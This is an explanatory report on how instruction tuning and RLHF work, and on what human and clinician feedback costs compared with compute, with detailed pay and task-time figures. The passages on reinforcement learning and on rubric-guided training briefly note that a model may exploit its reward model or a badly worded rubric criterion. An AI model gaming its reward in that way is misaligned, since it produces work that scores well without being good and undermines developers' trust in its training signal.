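# The cost and logistics of human feedback for instruction tuning, and who supplies clinicians' feedback

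## What is instruction tuning, and where do people come into it?

Instruction tuning is a stage in training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers take a model that has already learned the patterns of written language and train it further on instructions paired with good responses, or on people's judgements of responses, so that it does what users ask. People have to supply this material. A careful writer with no special training can often do this for everyday requests, but a request about a patient's treatment calls for a clinician, i.e. a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other professional who treats patients. Clinicians' time is expensive and much of their work involves confidential records, so the kind of feedback that AI companies buy in bulk for general use is hard to get in medicine.

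### Predicting text and obeying a request

Pre-training, the first stage, needs no human labels. The model works through a very large corpus and at each point predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The right answer is the token that actually follows in the corpus, so a program can check every prediction and adjust the model to make that token more probable next time. *Creation and Adoption of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Shah, Entwistle and Pfeffer, 2023), an article in the medical journal JAMA, gives a toy example. If a corpus held only the questions "where are we going" and "where are we at", a model would learn to give "going" a probability of one half after "where are we". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned such probabilities from roughly 500 billion tokens.

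A model trained in this way continues whatever text it receives, including an instruction. Shah and colleagues report that when someone asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it produced more requests of the same form, such as one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Fortune (2022) described the same behaviour, with climate change and the big bang as the follow-up topics. These continuations are reasonable predictions, since a request like that probably appears on the web most often in a list of similar exercises. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from safely and effectively doing what the user wants.

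GPT-3 could often do a task if the user presented it as text to continue, e.g. by putting a few finished examples before the new request so that an answer became the most likely continuation. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the further training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone.

### The InstructGPT procedure

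This training produced the InstructGPT models, which became the default on OpenAI's paid service in January 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made them. Developers have since replaced many parts of the method but still use its vocabulary.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits and pays people to produce training or test data). It chose them with a screening test of tact and judgement, not professional knowledge. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked model responses and wrote responses to delicate prompts. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with its researchers' own. Those who passed received training, detailed written instructions and access to a chat room where researchers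 answered their questions.

GPT-3 did not follow plain instructions, so customers rarely sent them, and the labellers had to write the first prompts themselves. These included arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on uses that customers had described when they applied for access. Once an early tuned model was available, customers' own prompts to it became the larger source. OpenAI took these only from its Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where it notified users that their prompts might be used to train later versions. It kept at most 200 prompts per user and filtered personally identifiable information out of the training set.

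Three datasets came out of this, one for each step of the training:

| Dataset | Training prompts | Validation prompts | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 (11,295 from labellers, 1,430 from customers) | 1,653 | A written response |
| Rankings | 33,207 (6,623 from labellers, 26,584 from customers) | 17,887 | An ordering of four to nine responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 (all from customers) | 16,185 | Nothing |

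In the first step, labellers wrote demonstrations, which are responses for the model to imitate. GPT-3 trained on these much as it had on its original corpus, by predicting each next token, but each text was now an instruction followed by a good answer. The demonstrations were often short. Half of those for labeller-written prompts were 18 tokens or fewer, or about a dozen words. OpenAI also made several training items from a single labeller's instruction by swapping the worked examples, so the number of separately written tasks was smaller than the table suggests.

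For the second step labellers stopped writing and started comparing. Each saw between four and nine model responses to one prompt and put them in order from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, hence 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine, and the training set as a whole must have held somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. OpenAI used these to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For every pair in which a labeller preferred response a to response b, training reduces the quantity

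−log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The σ term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeller would prefer a. Equal scores give 0.5, a one-point lead for a gives 0.73 and a three-point lead gives 0.95. The loss is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong preference, so training on many pairs makes the scores match labellers' preferences more closely.

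Reinforcement learning then starts. The model that imitated the demonstrations writes a response to a new customer prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the model towards responses that score higher. No person reads anything at this stage. Because the reward model only roughly approximates a labeller's judgement, a model trained hard against it may learn to produce odd text that scores well but reads badly. OpenAI therefore subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the model's output drifts from what the demonstration-trained model would have written. It also mixed some of the original pre-training text back into the training after finding that the tuned models had become worse at standard language tests. Rankings, reward model and reinforcement learning together make up RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback),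 and a developer can repeat the cycle with rankings of the newer model's responses.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size (175 billion parameters) 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had much the same preferences. This is good evidence that the procedure works, if working means producing responses that labellers prefer. Any two training labellers agreed about which response was better in only 73% of cases, and they had to guess what the customer who wrote the prompt had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers. That may be good enough for advertising copy, but a labeller without medical training can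 judge only whether a response about a drug dose reads well, not whether it is right.

### What a clinician can supply

InstructGPT's labellers contributed instructions, demonstrations and rankings. Developers have since added a fourth contribution, the rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for the response to one prompt. A single clinical request can illustrate all four. *MedAlign* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023), a collection of requests that practising clinicians wrote, includes "Summarize the most recent annual physical with the PCP" (primary care physician). The patient and responses below are invented.

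The instruction is the request, and in medicine it usually comes with other information. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* (Nazar, 2025), a tutorial for clinicians, describes the usual unit as a triple of instruction, input and output. In medicine, the input is the patient's chart. An electronic health record (EHR) holds a patient's notes, test results, codes and prescriptions over time. US law treats health information that can be linked to an identifiable person as protected health information (PHI), and limits who may see it and where it may go. OpenAI could filter personal details out of its customers' prompts and lose little, but a model can't summarise a patient's physical without the record of it.

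For a demonstration, a clinician opens the record, finds the right visit and writes the answer: "Annual physical, 12 March. Blood pressure 148/92, up from 136/84 last year; lisinopril raised from 10 to 20 mg. Colonoscopy due this autumn. Recheck blood pressure in four weeks."

For a ranking, the clinician reads responses from models. Suppose the first gives these same facts in four lines, the second includes them somewhere in a page copied from the doctor's note, and the third is a neat summary of a later urgent-care visit for a cough. The clinician ranks them in that order. The ranking takes less writing than the demonstration did, but it doesn't record that the third response came last because it described the wrong visit. A reward model has to learn that from many other rankings.

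A rubric puts the reasons down in writing. Using the categories and weights of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the clinician might write:

- Essential (1.0): summarises the physical of 12 March
- Essential (1.0): gives the raised blood pressure and the change of dose
- Important (0.7): lists the colonoscopy and the blood-pressure recheck
- Pitfall (0.9): avoids any finding that is absent from the record
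- Optional (0.3): runs to no more than five lines

A model grader, a language model that scores responses in place of a person, then marks each line yes or no. The reward is the sum of the weights the response has earned, divided by the total of all the weights, here 3.9. The first response scores 1. The page-long one loses only the optional point and scores 0.92. The summary of the wrong visit is short and invents nothing, so it still earns 1.2 of the 3.9, or 0.31. A clinician might well think that too generous, and could lower the score by giving the first line more weight.

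Once written, the rubric can be used to score any number of responses to this request without the clinician. But it can't be reused for the next patient, and writing it requires reading the record about as closely as writing the demonstration does.

### From rankings to rubrics and checkable tasks

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how developers have come to rely less on rankings alone since 2022. Part of this change was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a known one or runs the model's code against tests. This suits mathematics and programming, where people don't need to judge which answer is better.

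Some medical questions also have numerical answers, but the reasoning behind the number may matter more than the number itself. One training example from Gunjal and colleagues is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer is about 150, because correcting the whole deficit quickly can itself do harm. The rubric gives separate credit for applying the formula, recommending the lower dose and explaining the difference. A program that checked only the final figure would give full credit to a lucky guess. Gunjal and colleagues treat a task that a program can check as a special case of a rubric, with one criterion and a definite answer.

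*Autorubric* (2026) notes that a rubric score can be inspected but cannot be verified deterministically like the result of a programmed check, because a model grader has to interpret the criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that because rubrics are written in prose, ambiguous wording can change the scores, and a model in training can learn to exploit a poorly written criterion.

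Experts' work has accordingly shifted from choosing between responses to writing down what a good response contains. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, or nearly ten per dialogue. Chen and colleagues call the cost of expert-written rubrics prohibitive, and in much current research language models write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, derive most of their medical rubrics from reference answers. *Rubricon* (2026) trains a model on machine-written rubrics and uses the physicians' criteria only to evaluate it.

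### The argument for shared clinical datasets

In 2023, when hospitals were beginning to try out general chatbots, Shah and colleagues complained that these models had not been pre-trained on medical records and that nobody had tuned them specifically for medical tasks. As a result, they argued, technology companies were deciding by default what was right for medicine. They said the medical profession had already made the mistake of leaving the design of most of its information systems to others. They urged it to discuss how to build shared instruction-tuning datasets that pair requests, such as one for a summary of a patient's past specialist visits, with valid responses. They also wanted health systems to train shared, open-source models on their own data.

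OpenAI's published figures for InstructGPT fit the complaint. Summarisation, the kind of task in the example above, made up 4.2% of customers' prompts in the ranking data, and extraction of facts from a text 1.9%. The claim is harder to check from outside for later commercial models, and Shah and colleagues themselves advise asking companies whether their models have seen medical data. In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes it as using conversations written by doctors and scored by physicians, and as covering documentation as well as consultations. Because it is a test, it does not establish that OpenAI tuned its models on similar material, but it does show that a leading developer is now collecting clinicians' judgements on clinical work.

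The InstructGPT results raise a more basic objection. The models could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, though both were very rare in the tuning data. If the ability to follow instructions carries over so easily, a model tuned on everyday requests might manage clinicians' requests too, and the profession would be paying for datasets it does not need. Shah and colleagues could reply that a summary of a patient's record can be fluent and follow the instructions but still be wrong, and that only someone who knows the work will notice. Their article makes a case for who should be in charge of the training data but reports no experiment on how much clinicians' examples would improve a model.

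## What does the feedback cost compared with pre-training?

Human feedback is a very small part of a model's cost if only computing is counted. That share changes if wages are included, and changes again if computing includes developers' experiments as well as the run that produced the finished model. Much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from these choices.

### Computing for InstructGPT and GPT-3

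OpenAI measured the computing for both models in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 arithmetic operations a second for a whole day, i.e. 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Pre-training the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 of these units. Training that model on demonstrations took another 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60. The two tuning runs therefore needed

(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 ≈ 1.8%

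of the computing that pre-training did. OpenAI concluded that, at least for its customers' tasks, more spending on tuning existing models would bring a better return than training larger ones.

The 1.8% leaves out the labellers' pay. OpenAI did state that collecting the data, too, had cost only a fraction of what it spent on GPT-3, but it gave no amount. A rough calculation shows how cheap the labour would have to be to stay below the computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, turn operations into dollars with the formula

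cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. They assume a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second that rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Take $2, with 25% utilisation for pre-training and for training on demonstrations, and 10% for reinforcement learning, which keeps chips less busy. GPT-3's pre-training then comes to about $700,000 and the two tuning runs to about $30,000.

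InstructGPT's labellers wrote or ranked responses for about 65,000 prompts, including those OpenAI kept for validation. Their pay would match the cost of the tuning runs at 46 cents a prompt, and the cost of pre-training at just under $11 a prompt. Chips were slower and more expensive when OpenAI trained these models, so both break-even prices were higher then, and OpenAI's statement about its costs is quite believable. Computing has become much cheaper since, but people still take as long to read and rank nine responses.

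### Labels against final training runs

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compare the estimated 2024 revenue of the main data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the reported computing costs of leading models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The vendors' total revenue was about 3.1 times the computing costs. Those costs cover only the training run that produced each released model, and exclude data centre construction and all earlier research.

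Zhu and Kang add two cases in which the developers published both the computing cost and the amount of training data. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, used about 140,000 samples and $500,000 of computing. If a person had labelled each sample for $100, the labels would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns plain-language questions into database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of computing. At $100 each, labels for those examples would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. Zhu and Kang point out that even if their estimate of the labelling cost is ten times too high, the ratios would still be about 3 and 17.

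The $100 is an assumption, and Zhu and Kang say it applies only if people did the labelling. MiniMax may have obtained some of its data from another company's model. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Still, $100 is not a high price for expert work. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a report on the Chinese data trade, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one item that records real users' behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan for a complex piece of work across several software tools. It also describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through many layers of subcontractors, leaving the people who did the work with 1.5 to 3 yuan (about 22 to 44 cents) an item. They labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. Labelling and computing cost the same at $3.57 a sample for MiniMax-M1 and 60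 cents for SkyRL-SQL, so careful expert labels would cost more than the computing for both models, while labels at the subcontracted workers' rates would cost less.

Both developers started from an existing model, and the computing figures cover only the further training, so these cases can't show that feedback costs more than pre-training. They do resemble the position of a hospital or small company that tunes a freely available model for clinical work. Somebody else has paid for the pre-training, the computing for the tuning is cheap, and people's time makes up nearly all of the bill.

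The market-wide ratio of 3.1 has different weaknesses. Vendors' revenue is an imperfect measure of what developers spend on feedback, because vendors have other customers and other products. By 2026 Mercor was also building tests of AI agents for ordinary companies, as its chief executive describes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). It had also moved into reinforcement-learning environments, which are replicas of office software where a model can practise tasks and receive a score. According to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026), Mercor's experts write the tasks and scoring rubrics, while engineers at Deeptune, which Mercor acquired, build the applications in which the tasks run. Only the experts' part is human feedback in the usual sense. But vendors' revenue also excludes what developers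 pay people they hire directly.

The revenue estimates are uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg figure of about $870 million for Scale AI in 2024, but SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts that year's revenue above $1.4 billion, at least 60% more.

Zhu and Kang's growth figure is harder to accept. They report that spending on labels grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while final-run compute grew 1.3-fold. They say the result is largely due to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annualised revenue faster than any company before it, and they don't expect such rates to continue. The 88-fold figure is not plausible as growth in total spending. According to Huxiu, Forbes put Surge AI's 2024 revenue at about $1.2 billion, so Surge and Scale together took in at least $2 billion. If the total had grown 88-fold to reach $2 billion, the whole industry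 would have earned less than $25 million in 2023, when Scale was already an established supplier to the large developers. The figure may be an average of the firms' separate growth rates, which would give a tiny start-up as much weight as Scale.

### Counting the experiments as well

The two sides of the 3.1 ratio also differ in scope. The vendors' revenue covers all the data that developers bought in the year, including data for experiments and for models they never released, while the computing side covers only the final runs of a few released models. A fairer comparison would use R&D compute, which is all the computing used to develop models, including trial runs at various scales, machine-generated data, abandoned models and the final runs.

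Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. For two Chinese developers, they took R&D compute spending from documents published before the companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and estimated the cost of final runs from the models' known or likely size, using the formula above. Final runs made up 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. Without the Hailuo family of video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures for chip utilisation and rental price are guesses within a range. Still, the companies differ greatly in size and business, and final runs made up less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at all three.

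If data costs 3.1 times as much as final runs, it costs more than R&D compute only where final runs exceed 1/3.1, or 32%, of that compute. All three shares are well below this, so the ratio reverses. Data would cost about 30% as much as R&D compute with OpenAI's share (3.1 × 9.6%), 38% with Z.ai's and 70% with MiniMax's. Comparing the sums of money directly, without the 3.1, gives the same result. In 2024 Scale and Surge together took in between $2.1 billion and $2.6 billion from all their customers, depending on whose figure for Scale is right, which is about half of what OpenAI alone spent on R&D compute.

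A company's accounts provide another check, because payments for data must appear somewhere in them. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers (in millions of dollars):

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with all other spending) | 48 | 72 |
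| All other spending | included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Human data cost MiniMax at most 61% as much as R&D compute, even if it took up all of the company's other spending, which also covers advertising, rent and legal fees. The ceiling is 26% for Z.ai and 71% for Anthropic, whose figure also includes staff pay. The Anthropic estimate is the least reliable of the three because Epoch AI based it on press reports of late-2025 projections and treated the reported cost of "training" as R&D compute. If Anthropic counts some of its data purchases as training, the true ceiling is higher.

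The comparison depends heavily on which compute spending is counted. For MiniMax, the hypothetical $14 million for labels is 28 times the cost of MiniMax-M1's reinforcement-learning run, but only a tenth of what the company spent on R&D compute in the year it released the model.

Zhu and Kang could argue that final-run compute is the right measure for a developer who wants to repeat a known result and can skip the experiments. That is reasonable, though it suits a follower better than a company at the frontier. Neither measure isolates pre-training, because R&D compute includes experiments on post-training and a modern final run includes post-training too. Unusually, OpenAI published separate figures for pre-training and post-training for InstructGPT. For newer models, we can say only that human data costs less than the computing as a whole.

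### The unpaid writing in the corpus

These estimates all cover money that somebody pays, but pre-training also depends on a vast amount of writing that developers have mostly not paid for. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to hire people to write from scratch the training data of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which comes to $2.14 per thousand words. At three quarters of a word per token, GPT-3's corpus of roughly 500 billion tokens would cost about $800 million.

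For every model in the study, the writing would have cost at least 10 times as much as the training, and usually between 10 and 1,000 times as much. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. Training costs include hardware, energy and, for some models, the salaries of research staff.

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately set both assumptions too low. Thirty words a minute is a slow typing speed, but it allows no time for thinking. At that rate, their own paper would have taken about two hours to write, and they acknowledge in a footnote that it took considerably longer. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 by this method, whereas its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing.

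The estimate is less cautious in another respect, because it prices every word in the corpus, including boilerplate and near-copies that nobody would commission. A developer who had to pay would buy far less text and choose it more carefully. Many of the writers were also paid by an employer at the time, or wrote for their own reasons. Kandpal and Raffel make a moral argument about what developers owe writers, and they concede that few developers could pay. Of ten developers they examined, eight would have had to spend more than a tenth of a year's revenue on their corpus, including three that would have had to spend more than a full year's revenue. Publishers and social media companies have sold licences to their text, but most writers receive nothing.

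If one accepts the imputed cost, pre-training is again by far the more expensive stage, because it uses nearly all of the writing. The method does not carry over to clinicians' feedback. At this rate, a 29-word summary of a patient's annual physical would be worth six cents, because it takes a minute to type. That figure leaves out the time spent reading the record and the years of training that made the summary reliable.

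### Spending on human data up to late 2026

Vendors' revenue has risen steeply since 2024. The best figures are for Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train and test models. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026. That was 70% more than in the whole of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. About 91% of the half-year's revenue, or $560 million, came from developers of foundation models. Mercor has named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its largest customers.

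Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, quotes Foody as saying that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. Annualised revenue is normally one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Mercor took in about $170 million that month, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the half-year. As long as vendors keep growing, adding up their annualised revenues will overestimate yearly spending. The same applies to Handshake, a former job site for graduates, whose annualised revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion, according to The Information.

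Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be some $410 million for the half-year, according to company documents described in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor forecasts a margin of 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. It also expects the big laboratories' share of its revenue to fall below a third by 2030. If the margin forecast holds, contractors will receive no more than 44 cents of each dollar customers pay in 2030, even if their hourly rates rise.

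Figures from the laboratories are scarcer and come mostly from leaks. OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and reinforcement-learning environments in 2025 and expected this to reach $8 billion by 2030, according to ForkLog's *Office AI*, which draws on reporting by The Information. It expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025, about $2 billion more than it had budgeted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. The planned $1 billion is about 11% of that. TechSpot later put OpenAI's total research and development expense for 2025 at $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, one of its main suppliers of computing. The planned $1 billion is 5% of the total and 9% of the payments to Microsoft.

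Anthropic may devote a larger share to such data. ForkLog repeats a rumour that it might spend up to $1 billion in a year on environments alone, which would be about a quarter of its R&D compute spending for 2025. This is weak evidence, because the figure is a rumoured upper limit and environments are partly a software expense.

An older forecast, reported in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, had OpenAI's spending on training data falling from $500 million in the then-current year to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. PC Gamer suggests that OpenAI might be planning to rely more on machine-generated text. PC Gamer assigns the forecast's revenue estimate of about $4 billion to 2025, but the forecast appears to date from 2024. TechSpot reports actual revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024 and $13.07 billion for 2025, so the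 estimate fits only the earlier year. By 2025 OpenAI was planning to spend twice the $500 million, and its later projection for 2030 is forty times the $200 million. The two forecasts may not cover the same things, as "training data" could include licences for published text, and the later one includes environments. Even so, the older forecast is no longer good evidence that demand for human data is about to shrink.

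Estimates of the whole market's size differ. *Feeding the machine*, a Verge article from December 2025, says there are no good statistics but reports rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. *A Stargate for Data*, written by willdepue in 2026, puts sales by all vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding laboratories' internal work. If OpenAI planned to spend only $1 billion, the other four or so large buyers would have had to spend more than $2 billion each to reach the Verge's figure, which seems high.

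Estimates of Chinese spending also conflict. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American vendors, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Huxiu puts the core Chinese budget for advanced data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million. Both can be right only if Huxiu's figure excludes purchases abroad.

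These disagreements make little difference to the comparison with computing. OpenAI and Anthropic alone spent about $13 billion on training in 2025, more than the $10 billion that the Verge gives for the whole industry's data purchases. OpenAI expected to spend up to $19 billion in 2026. The figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) is for the first half of that year. It includes the cost of serving customers, but it is sixteen times what Mercor earned from all model developers in the same six months. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Mercor has grown about as fast, but from a far smaller base.

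willdepue expects the gap to close, with laboratories spending over $100 billion a year on data by 2030, because developers are running out of useful public text and will have to buy or commission what they need. OpenAI's own projection of $8 billion is much more modest. It would take a dozen developers with that budget to reach $100 billion, and OpenAI expects to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030, according to The Decoder.

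## What does one clinician-written example cost?

The industry's totals are little help to a hospital or small company that wants a few thousand examples of its own. Its bill depends mainly on how long clinicians take and how much they earn:

cost per accepted example = (writing time + review time) × hourly pay / (share of examples accepted × share of the buyer's price that reaches the worker)

Writing time covers all of the first clinician's work, including reading the patient's record. Review time is the time a second clinician spends checking the result. For simplicity, the formula uses the same pay rate for both. Dividing by the share accepted accounts for rejected examples, since a buyer who pays for every example but keeps half pays twice as much for each one it keeps. The last term accounts for the vendor's cut. Workers receive the whole price when a buyer hires them directly, and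 about two thirds of it at Mercor.

### Clinicians' pay

The most detailed figures are doctors' reports of their own pay. Mozibox's *What Doctors Are Earning to Train Medical AI* summarizes 34 reports from 2025 and 2026, which range from $50 to $420 an hour, with a median of $170 and a mean of $180. Mozibox is a careers site that helps doctors find such work, so it benefits if the market looks attractive. An earlier snapshot, Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation*, lists 23 reports individually. The table compares 20 of them with mean wages for May 2025 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026).

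| Specialty | Reports | Reported pay for AI work, per hour | Mean US wage, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiology | 6 | $110–$300 | $173 |
| Emergency medicine | 4 | $120–$300 | $153 |
| Psychiatry, including child psychiatry | 3 | $100–$160 | $130 |
| General paediatrics | 2 | $150–$190 | $102 |
| Internal medicine | 2 | $190 (both) | $128 |
| Family medicine | 1 | $145 | $123 |
| Neurology | 1 | $160 | $129 |
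| Radiology | 1 | $420 | $183 |

These samples are too small to estimate a rate for any one specialty. The single radiologist raises the mean of the 23 reports by about $10. Three of the four emergency medicine reports list the same executive rank and more than a year's experience, so they may well come from one doctor who worked for three vendors at $120, $200 and $300 an hour. If so, the choice of vendor affects pay at least as much as the specialty does.

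The official median pay for all physicians is $130 an hour, and the mean is $133. The median reported rate of $170 is about 30% higher. The real gap may be wider, because the official hourly figure is annual pay divided by 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week. A doctor who earns the mean of $277,260 but works 50 hours a week makes about $107 an hour. But contractors have to pay for their own insurance and pensions, and Mozibox quotes a doctor who believes most of those doing this work could earn more by taking extra shifts. For someone who already has a full-time job, an extra shift is probably the better comparison, and it may pay well above the average salaried hour.

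Advertised rates are somewhat lower than the self-reported ones. Mercor's *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)*, a standing advertisement for US-licensed doctors, offers $115 to $150 an hour. An advertisement on Mediabistro for physicians in the US, UK, Canada or Australia offers $130 to $170, with $30 more for top performers. Mercor's *Medical Expert*, which is open to nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals as well as doctors, mentions past listings at $60 to $180. For comparison, Fortune (2026) found Mercor offering from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts.

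AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares 15 platforms that were advertising medical and nursing work on 4 December 2026. Median advertised rates ranged from $37 an hour at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI. Part of that gap must come from differences in the platforms' mix of nurses and doctors, and of countries. Advertised rates are also only what vendors hope to pay, and nobody publishes how many hours clinicians work at each rate.

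Outside the US, the best evidence is what research projects paid, and the amounts vary widely. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the HealthBench test, paid physicians about 860,000 yen for some 80 hours, or roughly $70 an hour. *MedSonor* (2026), which tested a model that listens to clinical audio, paid six physicians 1,000 yuan each for an hour and a half, or nearly $100 an hour. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the Chinese company Ant Group, paid $24. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians with at least five years' experience $4 for a task that took about 30 minutes, and described this as competitive. That is $8 an hour, a sixth of what a US registered nurse earns, though it may be competitive for text annotation.

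Full-time jobs in China pay better than that last figure suggests. Yicai's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026), which interviews three people who had left such jobs, reports advertised salaries of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan a month (about $1,500 to $7,400). One of the three earned 13,000 yuan a month scoring a health chatbot's conversations, after earning about 5,000 yuan a month in community clinics.

### Time per task

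Reading the record is the slow part of responding to any request about a real patient. Fleming and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reviewing a record to answer a question about one patient can take 30 minutes or more. Tasks are much faster when all the necessary information is on one screen. In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), a study of tests of diagnostic ability, three clinical doctoral students took around two minutes to analyse a medical question and two responses. In *MedPAIR* (2025), medical students and other trainees took 3.3 minutes on average to answer an exam question and mark which sentences of the patient's description were relevant.

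Marking errors takes longer if the clinician has to look for evidence. The medical experts in *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, needed about 20 minutes for each claim. The longest times were in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test for medical models, whose physicians took 8 to 16 hours to write each case.

| Task | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two models' responses | 45 seconds | *MedSonor* |
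| Analyse a question and two responses | 2 minutes | *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* |
| Answer an exam question and mark relevant sentences | 3.3 minutes | *MedPAIR* |
| Label a preference three times, then revise and audit a machine-drafted rubric | 5.4 minutes in total | Lyu and colleagues |
| Check a medical claim | 20 minutes | *Decide less, communicate more* |
| Compare two responses and verify a detailed rubric | 30 minutes | *ProMedical* |
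| Write a test case, then have it reviewed | 10–20 hours | *ClinConsensus* |

The 5.4-minute figure is hard to believe. It comes from dividing 632.2 hours of physicians' work by 7,034 finished examples. For each example, three physicians chose the better response. A language model then drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, one physician suggested changes and another audited them, and the pair went through this 1.34 times on average. Each example therefore needed nearly six readings, at under a minute each. Physicians could perhaps pick the better of two short responses that quickly, but they could not weigh a dozen criteria. Either some of the work wasn't logged or many of the checks were cursory. ProMedical's physicians spent more than five times as long on a broadly similar job.

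The figures for ClinConsensus are also hard to reconcile. It spent about 1.6 million yuan building 2,500 cases, or 640 yuan ($94) a case. If each case took at least ten hours to write and review, the physicians earned no more than 64 yuan ($9) an hour.

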